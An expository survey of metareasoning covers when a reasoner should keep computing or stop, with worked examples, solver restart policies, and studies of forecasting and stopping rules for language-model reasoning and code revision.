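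The main example in Horvitz and colleagues' paper is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, delay could lead to cardiac arrest, but a patient put on a ventilator unnecessarily may be hard to wean off it. The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and an exact calculation may take too long.

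Suppose an unnecessary ventilator counts as a loss of 20 points and an untreated failure as a loss of 80. Using a ventilator is better whenever the probability of failure is above 20%. The program's current estimate is 15%, the average of the two results the finished calculation could give, 5% (with a 75% chance) and 45% (with a 25% chance). Acting now means no ventilator and an expected loss of 12 points. If the calculation is finished first, a result of 5% means no ventilator and an expected loss of 4 points, while a result of 45% means a ventilator and an expected loss of 11. The weighted average is 5.75, so finishing is worth 6.25 points minus the harm from the delay. If the only possible results were 10% and 18%, the patient would not get a ventilator either way, and finishing would be worth nothing.

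### A bet on a prime number

Once someone has ruled out every prime factor below 100, the probability that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime is 30%. A bet pays 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The best verdict now is "composite", which has an expected payoff of 0.7. A full test guarantees a correct verdict, which raises the expected payoff to 1, so the test is worth 0.3 minus its cost.

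A single Miller–Rabin test that a quarter of composites pass raises the average payoff from 0.7 to 0.825, so its net value is 0.125 minus the value of the computing time it uses. The number has a 52.5% chance of failing the test, which would prove it composite. If it passes, the probability that it is prime rises to 63%, and "prime" becomes the better answer.

Dividing by the next prime, 101, has no value because the verdict stays "composite" whatever the result. If 101 divides the number, the verdict is confirmed. If it doesn't, the probability of a prime rises only from 30% to 30.3%. The same is true of 103, 107 and each of the next 300 or so primes. The probability doesn't reach 50% until the divisors reach about 2,300, when one more division could change the verdict.

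| Divide by all primes up to | Further divisions, at most | Chance of a correct verdict | Gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (already done) | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 2,300 | 317 | 70% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,204 | 79% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 9,567 | 90% | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,473 | 100% | 0.30 |

Suppose each division costs a millionth of the prize. Continuing to a million takes about 27,000 divisions on average, because the work stops when a factor turns up. That costs about 0.03 of the prize and leaves a net gain of 0.27. Someone who values one division at a time would do none. If the same person started at 2,300, they would continue to the end, because from there each division by a prime p has roughly a 1 in p chance of finding a factor and correcting a wrong verdict.

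One-step valuation treats the next computation as if it were the last. Callaway and colleagues note that this leads to the right amount of thinking when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and too little when it doesn't. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that gets hit is so harmful that one reassuring simulation may not be enough to change the plan, while two or three might be.

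### Planning several computations ahead

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the whole course of thinking as a single decision problem with many steps. The state is the list of results so far. At each step the reasoner either performs another computation, at a cost c, or stops and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A policy, which is a rule for choosing at every state, is worth

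E[expected utility of the best action on stopping − c × N],

where N is the number of computations performed.

They prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule may stop too early but never stops too late. When the rule recommends stopping, it is right if it would still recommend stopping in every state that further computation could lead to. The primality bet fails this condition because the rule's recommendation changes after 2,300 divisions.

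By another theorem, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the primality bet, perfect information is worth 0.3, so if c were 0.01, the best policy would use at most 30 computations on average, too few for trial division to be practical.

The actual number of simulations can exceed any limit, though. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the second option yields a success or a failure. If the penalty c for each simulation is small, the best policy continues while successes and failures are nearly equal. They can stay nearly equal for any length of time, though longer runs are increasingly unlikely. Other cases have a firm limit. If the second option's success rate could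 be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

The value of a computation also depends on the other options available. Suppose A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case, and examining either costs 0.2. If the fallback option is worth 0, examining A first is better, because even B's lower value exceeds both the fallback and A's average value, so examining B alone wouldn't change the choice. If the fallback is worth 1, examining B first is better, because a bad result would lead the reasoner to choose the fallback. So a method that gives each computation a fixed score and picks the highest won't always choose the best one.

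Working out the best policy is often too slow, so Hay and colleagues propose a compromise, the "blinkered" policy. It looks any number of computations ahead, but only along sequences about a single action. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it clearly did better than the one-step rule, which soon got stuck where no single computation could change the choice.

They also modified a program for playing Go. The standard method, UCT, chooses which move to simulate as if each simulation were a pull on a slot machine, so it avoids moves that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and UCT has no rule for when to stop. At the current position, the modified program used an upper bound on the value of each simulation to choose which to run. It stopped when that bound was very low and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9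 board, it won 64% of games against UCT when each had 10,000 simulations per move.

The same cost-benefit account now appears in work on language models. *MetaCtrl* (2026) defines overthinking as continuing when further computation is no longer worth the time and resources it takes, and underthinking as stopping when further computation would still be worthwhile.

### Deciding what to compute also takes computation

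Metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to compute and when to stop, takes time and money from the work it controls. Even simple versions can be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has five hours to improve the delivery routes in three cities. If the company knows exactly how much it would save for every hour spent on each city, finding the best division of the hours is still NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

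In another of their problems, a robot can test three sites for gold, silver and copper before it digs at one. With five hours available, the best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, it should test for gold next, since copper is worth less than silver and finding it would not change where the robot digs. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard even when each site allows only one test and every result is worth −1, 0 or 1. A third problem, in which the agent chooses tests to find out what situation it is in, is even harder.

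These are worst-case results, and the routing problem is hard only in a weak sense. If the budget is a few hundred hours, a program can solve it by filling in a table. It is also easy when every extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that savings diminish this way in practice, because many algorithms need a setup phase before they make any progress. Their proof uses tasks that yield nothing at first and gains later, as the divisions do in the primality bet.

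In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study a Mars rover that has to plan while a sandstorm approaches. They prove that finding the best way to alternate planning and acting takes at most polynomially longer than planning alone. This result has limited practical use because their method may have to run the planner to the end to find out what more planning would achieve, and by then the rover no longer has to decide whether to keep planning. The rover would also have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

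The usual way to avoid this regress is to follow a rule that takes little computation, without reasoning at the time about whether to follow it. Lin and colleagues use the one-step rule and recalculate it at every step, so the agent can still decide to think more later. That worked well in their simulations, but it wouldn't help with the primality bet, where recalculating gives the same result, which is to stop.

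A program can also learn a rule in advance, which spreads the work of metareasoning over many later problems. Callaway and colleagues trained a rule that estimates the value of a computation from its one-step value, the value of perfect information and the penalty for each computation. They tested it on a yes-or-no prediction with at most 29 computations. It came within about 5% of the best possible policy at every penalty, and on average did 20% better than the one-step rule. The one-step value alone was enough to predict the true value when the penalty was 0.1, but the value of perfect information mattered more when it was 0.001, since a reasoner that can take many steps shouldn't judge the first one in isolation. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to improve UCT for the board game Hex, and the learned rules beat UCT when only a few computations were allowed.

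Whether explicit metareasoning pays for itself can also be tested directly, by charging it to the same budget as the work. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thinking Before Thinking*. In their system, a controller reviews progress, proposes next steps, judges which is worth its cost and assigns the work to other model calls. They compared it with a simpler agent that has the same workers but chooses each action in a single call. On a benchmark of rebuilding programs from their behaviour, the results with Claude Opus 4.8 were:

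| Budget in model calls | Explicit metareasoning | Simpler control |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 56.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,200 | 67.2% | 65.3% |

At the largest budgets, the metareasoning system scored higher in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, partly because it kept working. With GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, the simpler agent used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. The comparison doesn't show which part of the design helped, since the controller also keeps its notes differently. The controller is a language model that judges the options from instructions rather than calculating the value of a computation.

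### High uncertainty and high value

For a bet with equal stakes and a perfect test, a system should think longest about the questions it is least sure of. If the probability is p, the test is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is greatest at 50%. With unequal stakes, the test may be worth most at another probability, such as 20% in the ventilator example. If more thinking can't settle the question, as with the birthday of an obscure person, it has no value however uncertain the system is.

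Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, show that in agents the relation between uncertainty and the benefit of more computation can even reverse. They gave three small language models the option to search before acting, for example by simulating where several possible actions would lead. They compared outcomes with and without the search from the same point in a task, then correlated the benefit of searching with token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A positive correlation means that search helped more when the model was less certain.

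| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking factual claims | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Online shopping | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Programming | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |

Online shopping is the only task where the sign is the same for every model. On each of the other tasks, searching whenever entropy is high would therefore help some models and harm others. On the fact-checking task, one existing method had Qwen3-4B search when several sampled actions disagreed. The model used 16 times as many tokens as it did without search, and its success rate was 32% instead of 37%.

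Li and colleagues suggest that high entropy has two sources. Sometimes the agent has several workable options, and a search can find the best. At other times it lacks the evidence it needs, and a search only builds on a bad starting point. Whether the correlation is positive or negative then depends on which case is more common, and that varies with each model's prior knowledge.

Their test of this explanation had mixed results, so the explanation has less support than the reversal itself. Putting the needed evidence in the prompt for the multi-document questions raised the correlation for Qwen3-4B from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. Restricting the evidence should have lowered the correlation, but instead raised it to +0.12. The starting figure of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 in their main results for the same model and task.

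To fix this, they learn, for each model and task, which features of a situation predict that search will help. The learned rule had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task. When they reversed it, success on the multi-document questions fell from 95% to 58%. But on a planning task based on Minecraft crafting, where search mostly did harm, Qwen3-4B succeeded 23% of the time with the learned rule and 30% with no search.

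### When free thinking does harm

For an ideal reasoner, thinking that costs nothing can't make the expected result worse. Good published a short proof for free information in 1967. Before thinking, some action a* looks best. After thinking, the reasoner could still choose a* whatever the result, and on average that would be exactly as good as choosing it now. Choosing the best action after each result is at least as good as this, and it is better if some result would favour a different action. In symbols,

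Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ U(a | r) ≥ maxₐ U(a).

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof also covers pure thought with no new observation, as long as the reasoner's present probabilities defer to the later ones. He also sets out what else it assumes, with an example of how each assumption can fail:

- The investigation must not change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it.
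- The reasoner must expect its later beliefs to deserve trust. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would convince him the rocks were safe, so he arranged not to be able to act on it.
- The reasoner must go on to choose the action that then looks best. A compulsive loser learns correctly from the evidence and picks the worst option.
- The reasoner must eventually decide. Someone who always accepts another piece of free information never acts.

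Language models can fail the second condition. In the tests of belief drift, a chain of thought tended to push a model further towards its initial view, so its later confidence isn't always more trustworthy than its earlier confidence.

According to Li and colleagues, the agents in the search experiments are also unable to disregard the result of a search. Suppose an agent's first choice of action works 50% of the time, and the action that search recommends works 40% of the time in the same situations. An agent that knew this could ignore the recommendation and waste only the computation used to search. If the agent always follows the recommendation, searching lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points, however little computation the search takes. The agent can't easily check the recommendation either, because the same model proposes and evaluates the actions.

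A system that keeps its earlier answers can ignore a bad later one. The controller in Dahal and colleagues' system stores everything its workers produce and can submit any attempt. That helps only if it can recognise which attempt is right. On olympiad proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own proofs hardly separated correct proofs from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, while the controller's verdicts on the same model's proofs reached 0.88. For GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the controller's verdicts were almost no better than the workers' confidence.

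## Forecasting whether an unfinished attempt will succeed

When a system has worked on a problem for some time without solving it, the value of continuing depends on the chance that more work will succeed. The lack of a solution so far is evidence about that chance, and the strength of that evidence depends on the information the system already had.

Suppose each attempt is independent and has a known pass rate q. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

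1 − (1 − q)^K.

With a pass rate of 20%, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success and ten give 89%. If all ten fail, that is bad luck, and the eleventh still has a 20% chance.

A system rarely knows its pass rate on a new problem, though. Suppose it starts out considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of k failures in a row is then the average of (1 − q)^k over all rates, which is 1/(k + 1). The probability of k failures followed by a success is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures:

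1/(k + 2).

If all pass rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is one half before any attempts, one third after one failure and one twelfth after ten. The chance falls because each failure makes a low pass rate more likely, not because the problem has become harder.

The table compares three collections of problems. In each, half of all first attempts succeed.

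| Failures so far | Every problem has a pass rate of 50% | All pass rates equally common | Half the problems at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 98 | 50% | 1% | 10% |

To interpret a failure, a system needs an estimate of both the average pass rate and how much pass rates vary between problems. Estimating that variation takes several attempts at each of many problems.

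In the middle column, k + 1 further attempts after k failures give an even chance of a success. That is 10 more attempts after 9 failures and 100 more after 99. The average number of attempts needed is infinite, because the chance of needing more than k attempts falls only as 1/(k + 1).

### Heavy tails and restarts

Constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of rules, show a similar pattern within single problems. A typical solver fills in one value at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. If it chooses at random between options that look equally good, two runs on the same problem can take very different amounts of time.

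In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran such a solver 10,000 times on the same 11×11 Latin square, a grid to be filled so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. As they added more runs, the median number of backtracks settled at 1, while the average kept jumping. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million.

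They describe these run times with a power law,

P(X > x) ≈ C x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2,

where X is the run time and C is a constant. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. Its variance is infinite, and its mean is infinite too if α is 1 or less. The number of attempts in the middle column of the table above follows this law with α = 1. A real search space is finite, so its run times do have a limit, but the limit can be too remote to matter.

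A common explanation is that an unlucky early choice sends the solver into a region with no solutions, which it then searches exhaustively. The remedy is to restart with new random choices. If the solver abandoned each run on the Latin square after one backtrack, fewer than one in a thousand searches would still be unsolved after ten runs. Gomes and colleagues report that restarts made solvers up to a hundred times faster on hard planning, scheduling and circuit-design problems. Wörz and Lorenz later proved that restarts are useful for any algorithm with long-tailed run times.

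Restarting works here because the delay comes from the run, not the problem. *Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the difference with runs that take either 10 or 100 steps, with equal probability. If each run's length is drawn independently, the solver should restart after 10 steps, which takes 20 steps on average, compared with 55 if it lets every run finish. But suppose the problem determines the length, so that every run takes 10 steps on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. A solver that always restarts after 10 steps will never solve a hard problem, so the best fixed rule is to have no cutoff. A first run that passes 10 steps looks the same in both cases, but the solver should restart in the first case and let the run continue in the second.

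Most real cases lie in between, where each failed run changes the forecast for the next. *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, 2002) shows how to calculate the best policy for such cases in advance. That policy generally uses a series of different cutoffs.

For independent runs, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had settled two extreme cases in 1993. If the solver knows the distribution of run times and can observe only how long a run has lasted, a single fixed cutoff is best. If it knows nothing about the distribution, it can use cutoffs in the proportions

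1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, ...

and so on, with a run of twice the length after every two runs of a given length. In the seven runs shown, the solver spends four units of time on runs of each length. Whatever the best cutoff is, runs of about that length therefore get a fair share of the time. The expected time to a solution is within a logarithmic factor of the time with the best fixed cutoff, and no other schedule that works for every distribution can do better by more than a constant factor.

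### Learning to recognise an unlucky run

A forecast can use what a solver has done so far as well as how long it has run. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2001, online edition 2013), Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues trained a decision tree on 4,000 runs of a solver on one 34×34 Latin square with 380 empty cells. The tree used measurements from the first 1,000 choices in each run, including how deep the search went and how evenly the empty cells were spread across the grid, to forecast whether the run would take longer than the median. It was right on 96.3% of 1,000 new runs, compared with 48.9% for a forecast from the overall statistics.

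That was their best result. Across ten more puzzles, each with its own decision tree, accuracy averaged 81%. It was 71.5% when every run was on a different puzzle, and 60% with a general-purpose solver on a single puzzle. The lower figures matter more in practice, because a puzzle already solved 4,000 times doesn't need to be solved again.

Even a modestly accurate forecast can be useful. Suppose half of all runs would finish within 10,000 steps, but none within 1,000. A program watches each run for 1,000 steps, then restarts unless it forecasts that the run will finish by step 10,000. If forecasts are right with probability A, both for runs that would finish by then and for runs that wouldn't, half of the runs continue and each run takes at most 5,500 steps on average. A run produces a solution with probability 0.5A, so the expected total number of steps to reach a solution is at most 11,000/A.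 Without forecasts, the bound is 20,000. Forecasts therefore reduce the bound if they are more than 55% accurate, and at 90% accuracy it is about 12,200.

For their best-predicted puzzle, Horvitz and colleagues calculated that this kind of policy would take 27,000 steps on average, compared with 38,000 for the best fixed cutoff. They also trained separate forecasters for runs that had already lasted a certain time. On one puzzle with a median run of about 18,000 steps, accuracy rose from 78% for runs that had passed 5,000 steps to 85% for runs that had passed 11,000. Part of that rise may have occurred because most runs that pass 11,000 steps turn out to be long, which makes the outcome easier to guess.

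Kautz and colleagues worked out the best cutoffs for each forecast and tested them on new problems. The table gives the expected number of choices before a solution, except in the last row, which gives the median for a single run with no cutoff.

| Policy | Latin squares, specialised solver | Latin squares, general solver | Graph colouring | Delivery planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff depends on detailed forecast | 3,295 | 8,962 | 9,499 | 5,099 |
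| Best fixed cutoff | 6,534 | 12,551 | 13,894 | 6,402 |
| Schedule for unknown distributions | 12,804 | 29,320 | 38,623 | 17,359 |
| No cutoff (median) | 69,046 | 48,244 | 39,598 | 25,255 |

The forecasts saved 20% to 50% of the steps needed with the best fixed cutoff. Kautz and colleagues used the fewest steps in total when they watched each run for only ten choices. Watching for a hundred gave clearly more accurate forecasts, but the extra accuracy saved less time than the extra watching took.

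A good forecast can also lead to bad decisions. One policy classified each run as probably short or probably long, then used the cutoff that would be best if all runs were of that type. On the Latin squares with the specialised solver, it needed 17,617 steps, far more than the best fixed cutoff with no forecast. It did badly because it gave the long runs their own high cutoff when the solver could have replaced them with new runs. An unlucky run is worth continuing only if that takes fewer steps per success than starting again. If a fresh start takes 3,300 steps on average, another 500 steps with a 20% chance of success are worthwhile, because that is at most 2,500 steps per success. With a 10% chance, the figure could be as high as 5,000, and restarting is better.

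In these tests, each run used a new problem, so the solver could drop a hard problem for an easier one. A system that has to solve one particular problem cannot do this.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

A language model writing a long proof may be stuck, or it may have the right idea and need more time. The geometric formula 1 − (1 − q)^K doesn't account for the second possibility, because it treats every additional stretch of work as a new attempt. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, instead divide the work of a proof into finding a workable strategy and carrying it out.

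They measure work in equal blocks. Let p(k) be the probability that the model first finds a strategy in block k, and let ε(ℓ) be the probability that it completes the proof within ℓ blocks of finding one, counting the block in which it found it. A strategy found in block k leaves K − k + 1 blocks for execution, so the probability of a proof by block K is

s(K) = Σₖ p(k) × ε(K − k + 1),

where k runs from 1 to K. This kind of sum is called a convolution. Hasan and colleagues also assume that a model without a strategy has the same chance α of finding one in every block, so p(k) = α(1 − α)^(k−1).

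Three imaginary solvers show why the distinction matters. The first finds a strategy in 20% of blocks and always finishes the proof in the same block. The second and third find a strategy in 40% of blocks but finish in the same block only half the time. When they don't, the second always finishes by the end of the next block, and the third never finishes. All three solve 20% of problems in one block, but they should divide a budget of four blocks differently.

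| Use of four blocks | Finishes at once | Finishes within two blocks | Finishes at once or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attempts of one block | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Two attempts of two blocks | 59% | 77% | 54% |
| One attempt of four blocks | 59% | 83% | 44% |

The division makes no difference for the first solver, and the geometric formula is exact. The second solver does best with one long attempt, because it can use the extra time to complete strategies it has already found. The third does best with short attempts, because in a long one it can get stuck on a strategy that it will never complete.

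Hasan and colleagues measured the two stages on 57 olympiad problems, 35 from 2026 competitions and 22 from an existing benchmark. They left out geometry because models tend to turn it into algebra too long for people to check. In longer attempts, the model alternated between criticising and revising its proof for up to eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens each. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs. In 48 of 50 cases, a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with it about whether the proof was valid.

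The short-run pass rate was measured from 24 separate one-block attempts for each problem and model. To measure execution, the researchers gave the model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded when it completed a proof in each of three eight-block runs. The chance of discovery is the short-run pass rate divided by the chance of finishing in one block when given the strategy. With only three runs per problem, these estimates are noisy, so the preferred version of the method pulls them towards the pattern across all 57 problems.

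Given a strategy, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 by the eighth. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 113 to 153, so it often needed more time even when it had a strategy. Hasan and colleagues then forecast how many of 171 trials each model would solve in longer attempts without help. The table gives the root-mean-square error of these forecasts across the checkpoints, in solved trials.

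| Model | One attempt of up to eight blocks: geometric → two-stage | Two attempts of up to four blocks: geometric → two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.16 → 2.87 | 9.16 → 2.96 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.26 → 6.25 | 5.61 → 5.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.96 → 3.93 | 2.83 → 2.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.40 → 3.66 | 3.59 → 3.46 |

The two-stage forecast helped most for Claude Opus 4.8, the only model whose improvement was clearly larger than chance variation in the trials. For the GPT models, the geometric forecast was already close. Smoothing the geometric forecast in the same way left the Opus error at 7.20, so the gain came from measuring execution. As the theory predicts, the gain was concentrated in the 28 problems where Opus did not always finish within a block when given the strategy. Separating the stages cut the error for one long attempt on those problems from 5.50 to 1.86, even without smoothing,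 but brought no improvement on the 29 problems where Opus always finished.

On the 2026 problems, Opus succeeded in 43% of one-block attempts, but it did much worse when continuing runs that had already failed. In 48 of its long runs, the proof was still invalid after three blocks, and a fourth block produced a valid proof in only 3 (6%). When Hasan and colleagues supplied the strategy at that point, Opus solved 20 of the 48 in a single block, so many of the stalled runs had lacked a strategy rather than time to carry one out.

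Opus also solved 20 of those 48 trials when it had the strategy from the start, which supports the assumption that execution does not depend on when the model receives the strategy. The assumption fails for Muse Spark 1.2, which solved 34 of 71 trials with an early sketch and 17 with a late one, perhaps because its earlier failed work interfered.

### Continue or start again

After k blocks without a proof, a model can work on the same attempt for h more blocks or spend them on a new one. If the success curve s is known, continuing is better when

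s(k + h) − s(k) > (1 − s(k)) × s(h).

The left side is the probability that the attempt fails for k blocks and then succeeds within the next h. The right side is the probability that it fails for k blocks and a new attempt then succeeds within h. After one failed block, a new one-block attempt has a 20% chance of success for each of the three imaginary solvers. Continuing the original attempt has a 20% chance for the solver that finishes at once, 40% for the one that finishes within two blocks, and 15% for the one that finishes at once or never.

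Hasan and colleagues don't know the curve exactly, so they average both sides over their uncertainty about it. This matters because a failure may mean the problem is hard, which makes both continuing and restarting less likely to succeed.

They tested the rule at seven checkpoints, with one further block each time. Regret here is how many more trials would have been solved by choosing the option that turned out better on each problem.

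| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Two-stage forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

Choosing the better constant rule for each model with hindsight would give an average regret of 1.79, so following the forecasts gained about 0.3 of a trial out of 171. This small advantage is estimated from just three continued runs and six restarted runs per problem. For Muse, always restarting was better than following the forecasts.

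The forecasts are also much more accurate for the total across problems than for single problems. When Hasan and colleagues predicted how many of Opus's six attempts at each problem would succeed, the two-stage method reduced the error only from 0.93 to 0.86 attempts. A system deciding what to do about one problem needs a forecast for that problem.

It also wouldn't normally have a correct strategy, because someone would need to have solved the problem already. Hasan and colleagues therefore learned the general pattern from 38 problems and forecast the other 19 from short attempts alone. For Opus, the error was 5.04 solved trials, lower than the 6.24 for a smoothed geometric forecast but higher than the 3.40 with the sketches. For GPT-5.5, the geometric forecast was better.

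The size of the budget may also change how a model works on a problem. For four Muse attempts of two blocks each, the method predicted 78.5 solved trials, but Muse solved 93. Muse had solved 27% of problems in one block when that was its whole budget, but 35% in the first block of these two-block attempts. The instructions stated the budget, which might explain the difference, though Hasan and colleagues did not test this.

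All these calculations also assume that the system can tell when it has failed. In 38 of its 171 long unaided runs, Muse stopped early because it found no more gaps in its proof, although it had no valid proof at any checkpoint. GPT-5.4 did this 22 times, Opus did it four times, and GPT-5.5 never did.

### Progress through a chain of thought

The two-stage forecast doesn't use the contents of the unfinished proof. A language model's hidden states might show early signs of a long run, as constraint solvers did. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) define progress as the number of tokens written so far divided by the final length of the chain of thought. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of three small models to predict which tenth of the chain a token belonged to.

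On mathematics problems, the best probe for each model was right 30–36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and its mistakes were usually off by only one or two tenths. On chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which the probes had not seen in training, accuracy fell to 13–25%.

One likely reason is that the probes partly detect a token's position. In training, the 12,000th token was always at least three quarters of the way through its chain, because no chain was longer than 16,000 tokens. In a chain of 30,000 tokens, it is 40% of the way through. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that the signal may reflect position and typical length as well as real progress.

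They also trained the models to write a progress percentage as they worked. In mathematics, the best model, a version of Qwen3-4B, was off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for a simple forecast that divided the current position by the average length for the same set of problems. The smallest model was off by 28 points. Reporting 50% every time would have been more accurate than that if the reports were evenly spaced. On logic puzzles, a forecast from the typical length was off by 6 points, compared with 16 for the best model, but that forecast had an advantage because it used the lengths of the finished chains it was forecasting.

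Better progress forecasts should be possible. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B continue the same partial chain eight times, the implied progress varied by less than 3 points on average. The remaining length was therefore much more predictable than one would infer from the model's reports.

A perfect progress bar would not predict whether an answer will be correct, because a chain of thought that ends in a mistake also reaches 100%. The trained version of Qwen3-4B answered fewer than 2% of the logic puzzles correctly, yet its progress reports were as accurate there as in mathematics, where it answered 58% correctly. For the Latin squares, predicting when the solver would finish also meant predicting when it would succeed, since every square had a solution and the solver stopped only when it found one. For a language model, the remaining length indicates how much more computation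 the attempt needs, but estimating whether the answer will be right requires a separate forecast.

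## When to stop thinking about one problem

After each step, a system can submit its best answer so far or take another step. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. The best rule compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of continuing, after accounting for the time and computation the next step would use.

Let x be the state of the work after k steps, g(x) the value of stopping there and c the cost of a step. If the system can take at most N steps, the value of being in state x is

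Vₖ(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′)] },

where x′ is the state after one more step and E averages over what that step might produce. After the last step the system has to stop, so V_N(x) = g(x). That fixes the values at the second-to-last step, which fix the ones before, and so on back to the start.

Suppose a program can write up to three drafts of some code. Tests give each draft a score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each point is worth a cent, each draft costs 2 cents, and the program must submit its latest draft.

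- A third draft would score 50 on average, so after the second draft, continuing is worth 50 − 2 = 48 cents. The program should submit the second draft if it scores at least 48.
- The second draft has a 48% chance of falling short, in which case the program continues and expects 48 cents. It has a 52% chance of scoring at least 48, with an average of 74. The weighted average is 61.5, so after the first draft, continuing is worth 59.5 cents.
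- The program should therefore submit the first draft if it scores at least 59.5. By the same calculation, the whole problem is worth 65.7 cents.

The program should accept lower scores as its chances run out, unless it can keep its best draft. In that case, it should stop once it scores 80 or above, however many drafts remain. A new draft beats a score of x with probability (100 − x)/100, and by (100 − x)/2 points on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (100 − x)²/200. At a score of 80, this equals the 2 cents that a draft costs. Because the best score never falls, later drafts cannot offer a larger expected improvement. Keeping the best draft raises the value of the problem to 69.8 cents.

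### One threshold for revising code

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, proved a similar result for language models that revise their own work. After each revision, a test suite gives the code a score between 0 and 1. The best rule is to stop once the score reaches a single threshold, which is the same at every step, provided that:

- the next score depends only on the current best score and on chance
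- a better current score never makes the next one worse
- the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises
- the system keeps its best version
- every revision costs the same, and the value of the code is proportional to its score.

Hammar and colleagues checked these conditions on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures correctness, running time and memory use. Three small commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, revised their code ten times on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and each round cost between a quarter of a cent and one cent. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process that predicts the next score from the current one, then used simulation to find the best threshold. On 50 new tasks, the threshold rule had a higher average payoff after costs than any fixed number of rounds from one to six and an adaptive rule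 from earlier work. This held for all three models and for each of the four values the researchers placed on quality.

The first condition is doubtful because it treats a task that has failed nine times like one that has failed once, although repeated failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Code that fails its tests scores 0, so the rule keeps revising the code for a hopeless task until the ten-round limit. The rule also needs a trustworthy score after every step. A test suite provides one for code, but an unfinished chain of thought has no score, so rules for reasoning models use a measure of confidence instead.

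### Certainty, probes and agreement

One rule stops the reasoning when the model assigns a high enough probability to the wording of its answer. The system interrupts the chain of thought at intervals, adds text that ends the thinking, and has the model write an answer. If the average probability of the answer's tokens passes a threshold such as 95%, the system submits the answer. If not, it discards the answer and the model resumes reasoning. Each check takes only a few tokens. But once a chain contains a candidate answer, the model assigns a probability near 1 to repeating it, so this rule may stop at the first candidate even if it is wrong.

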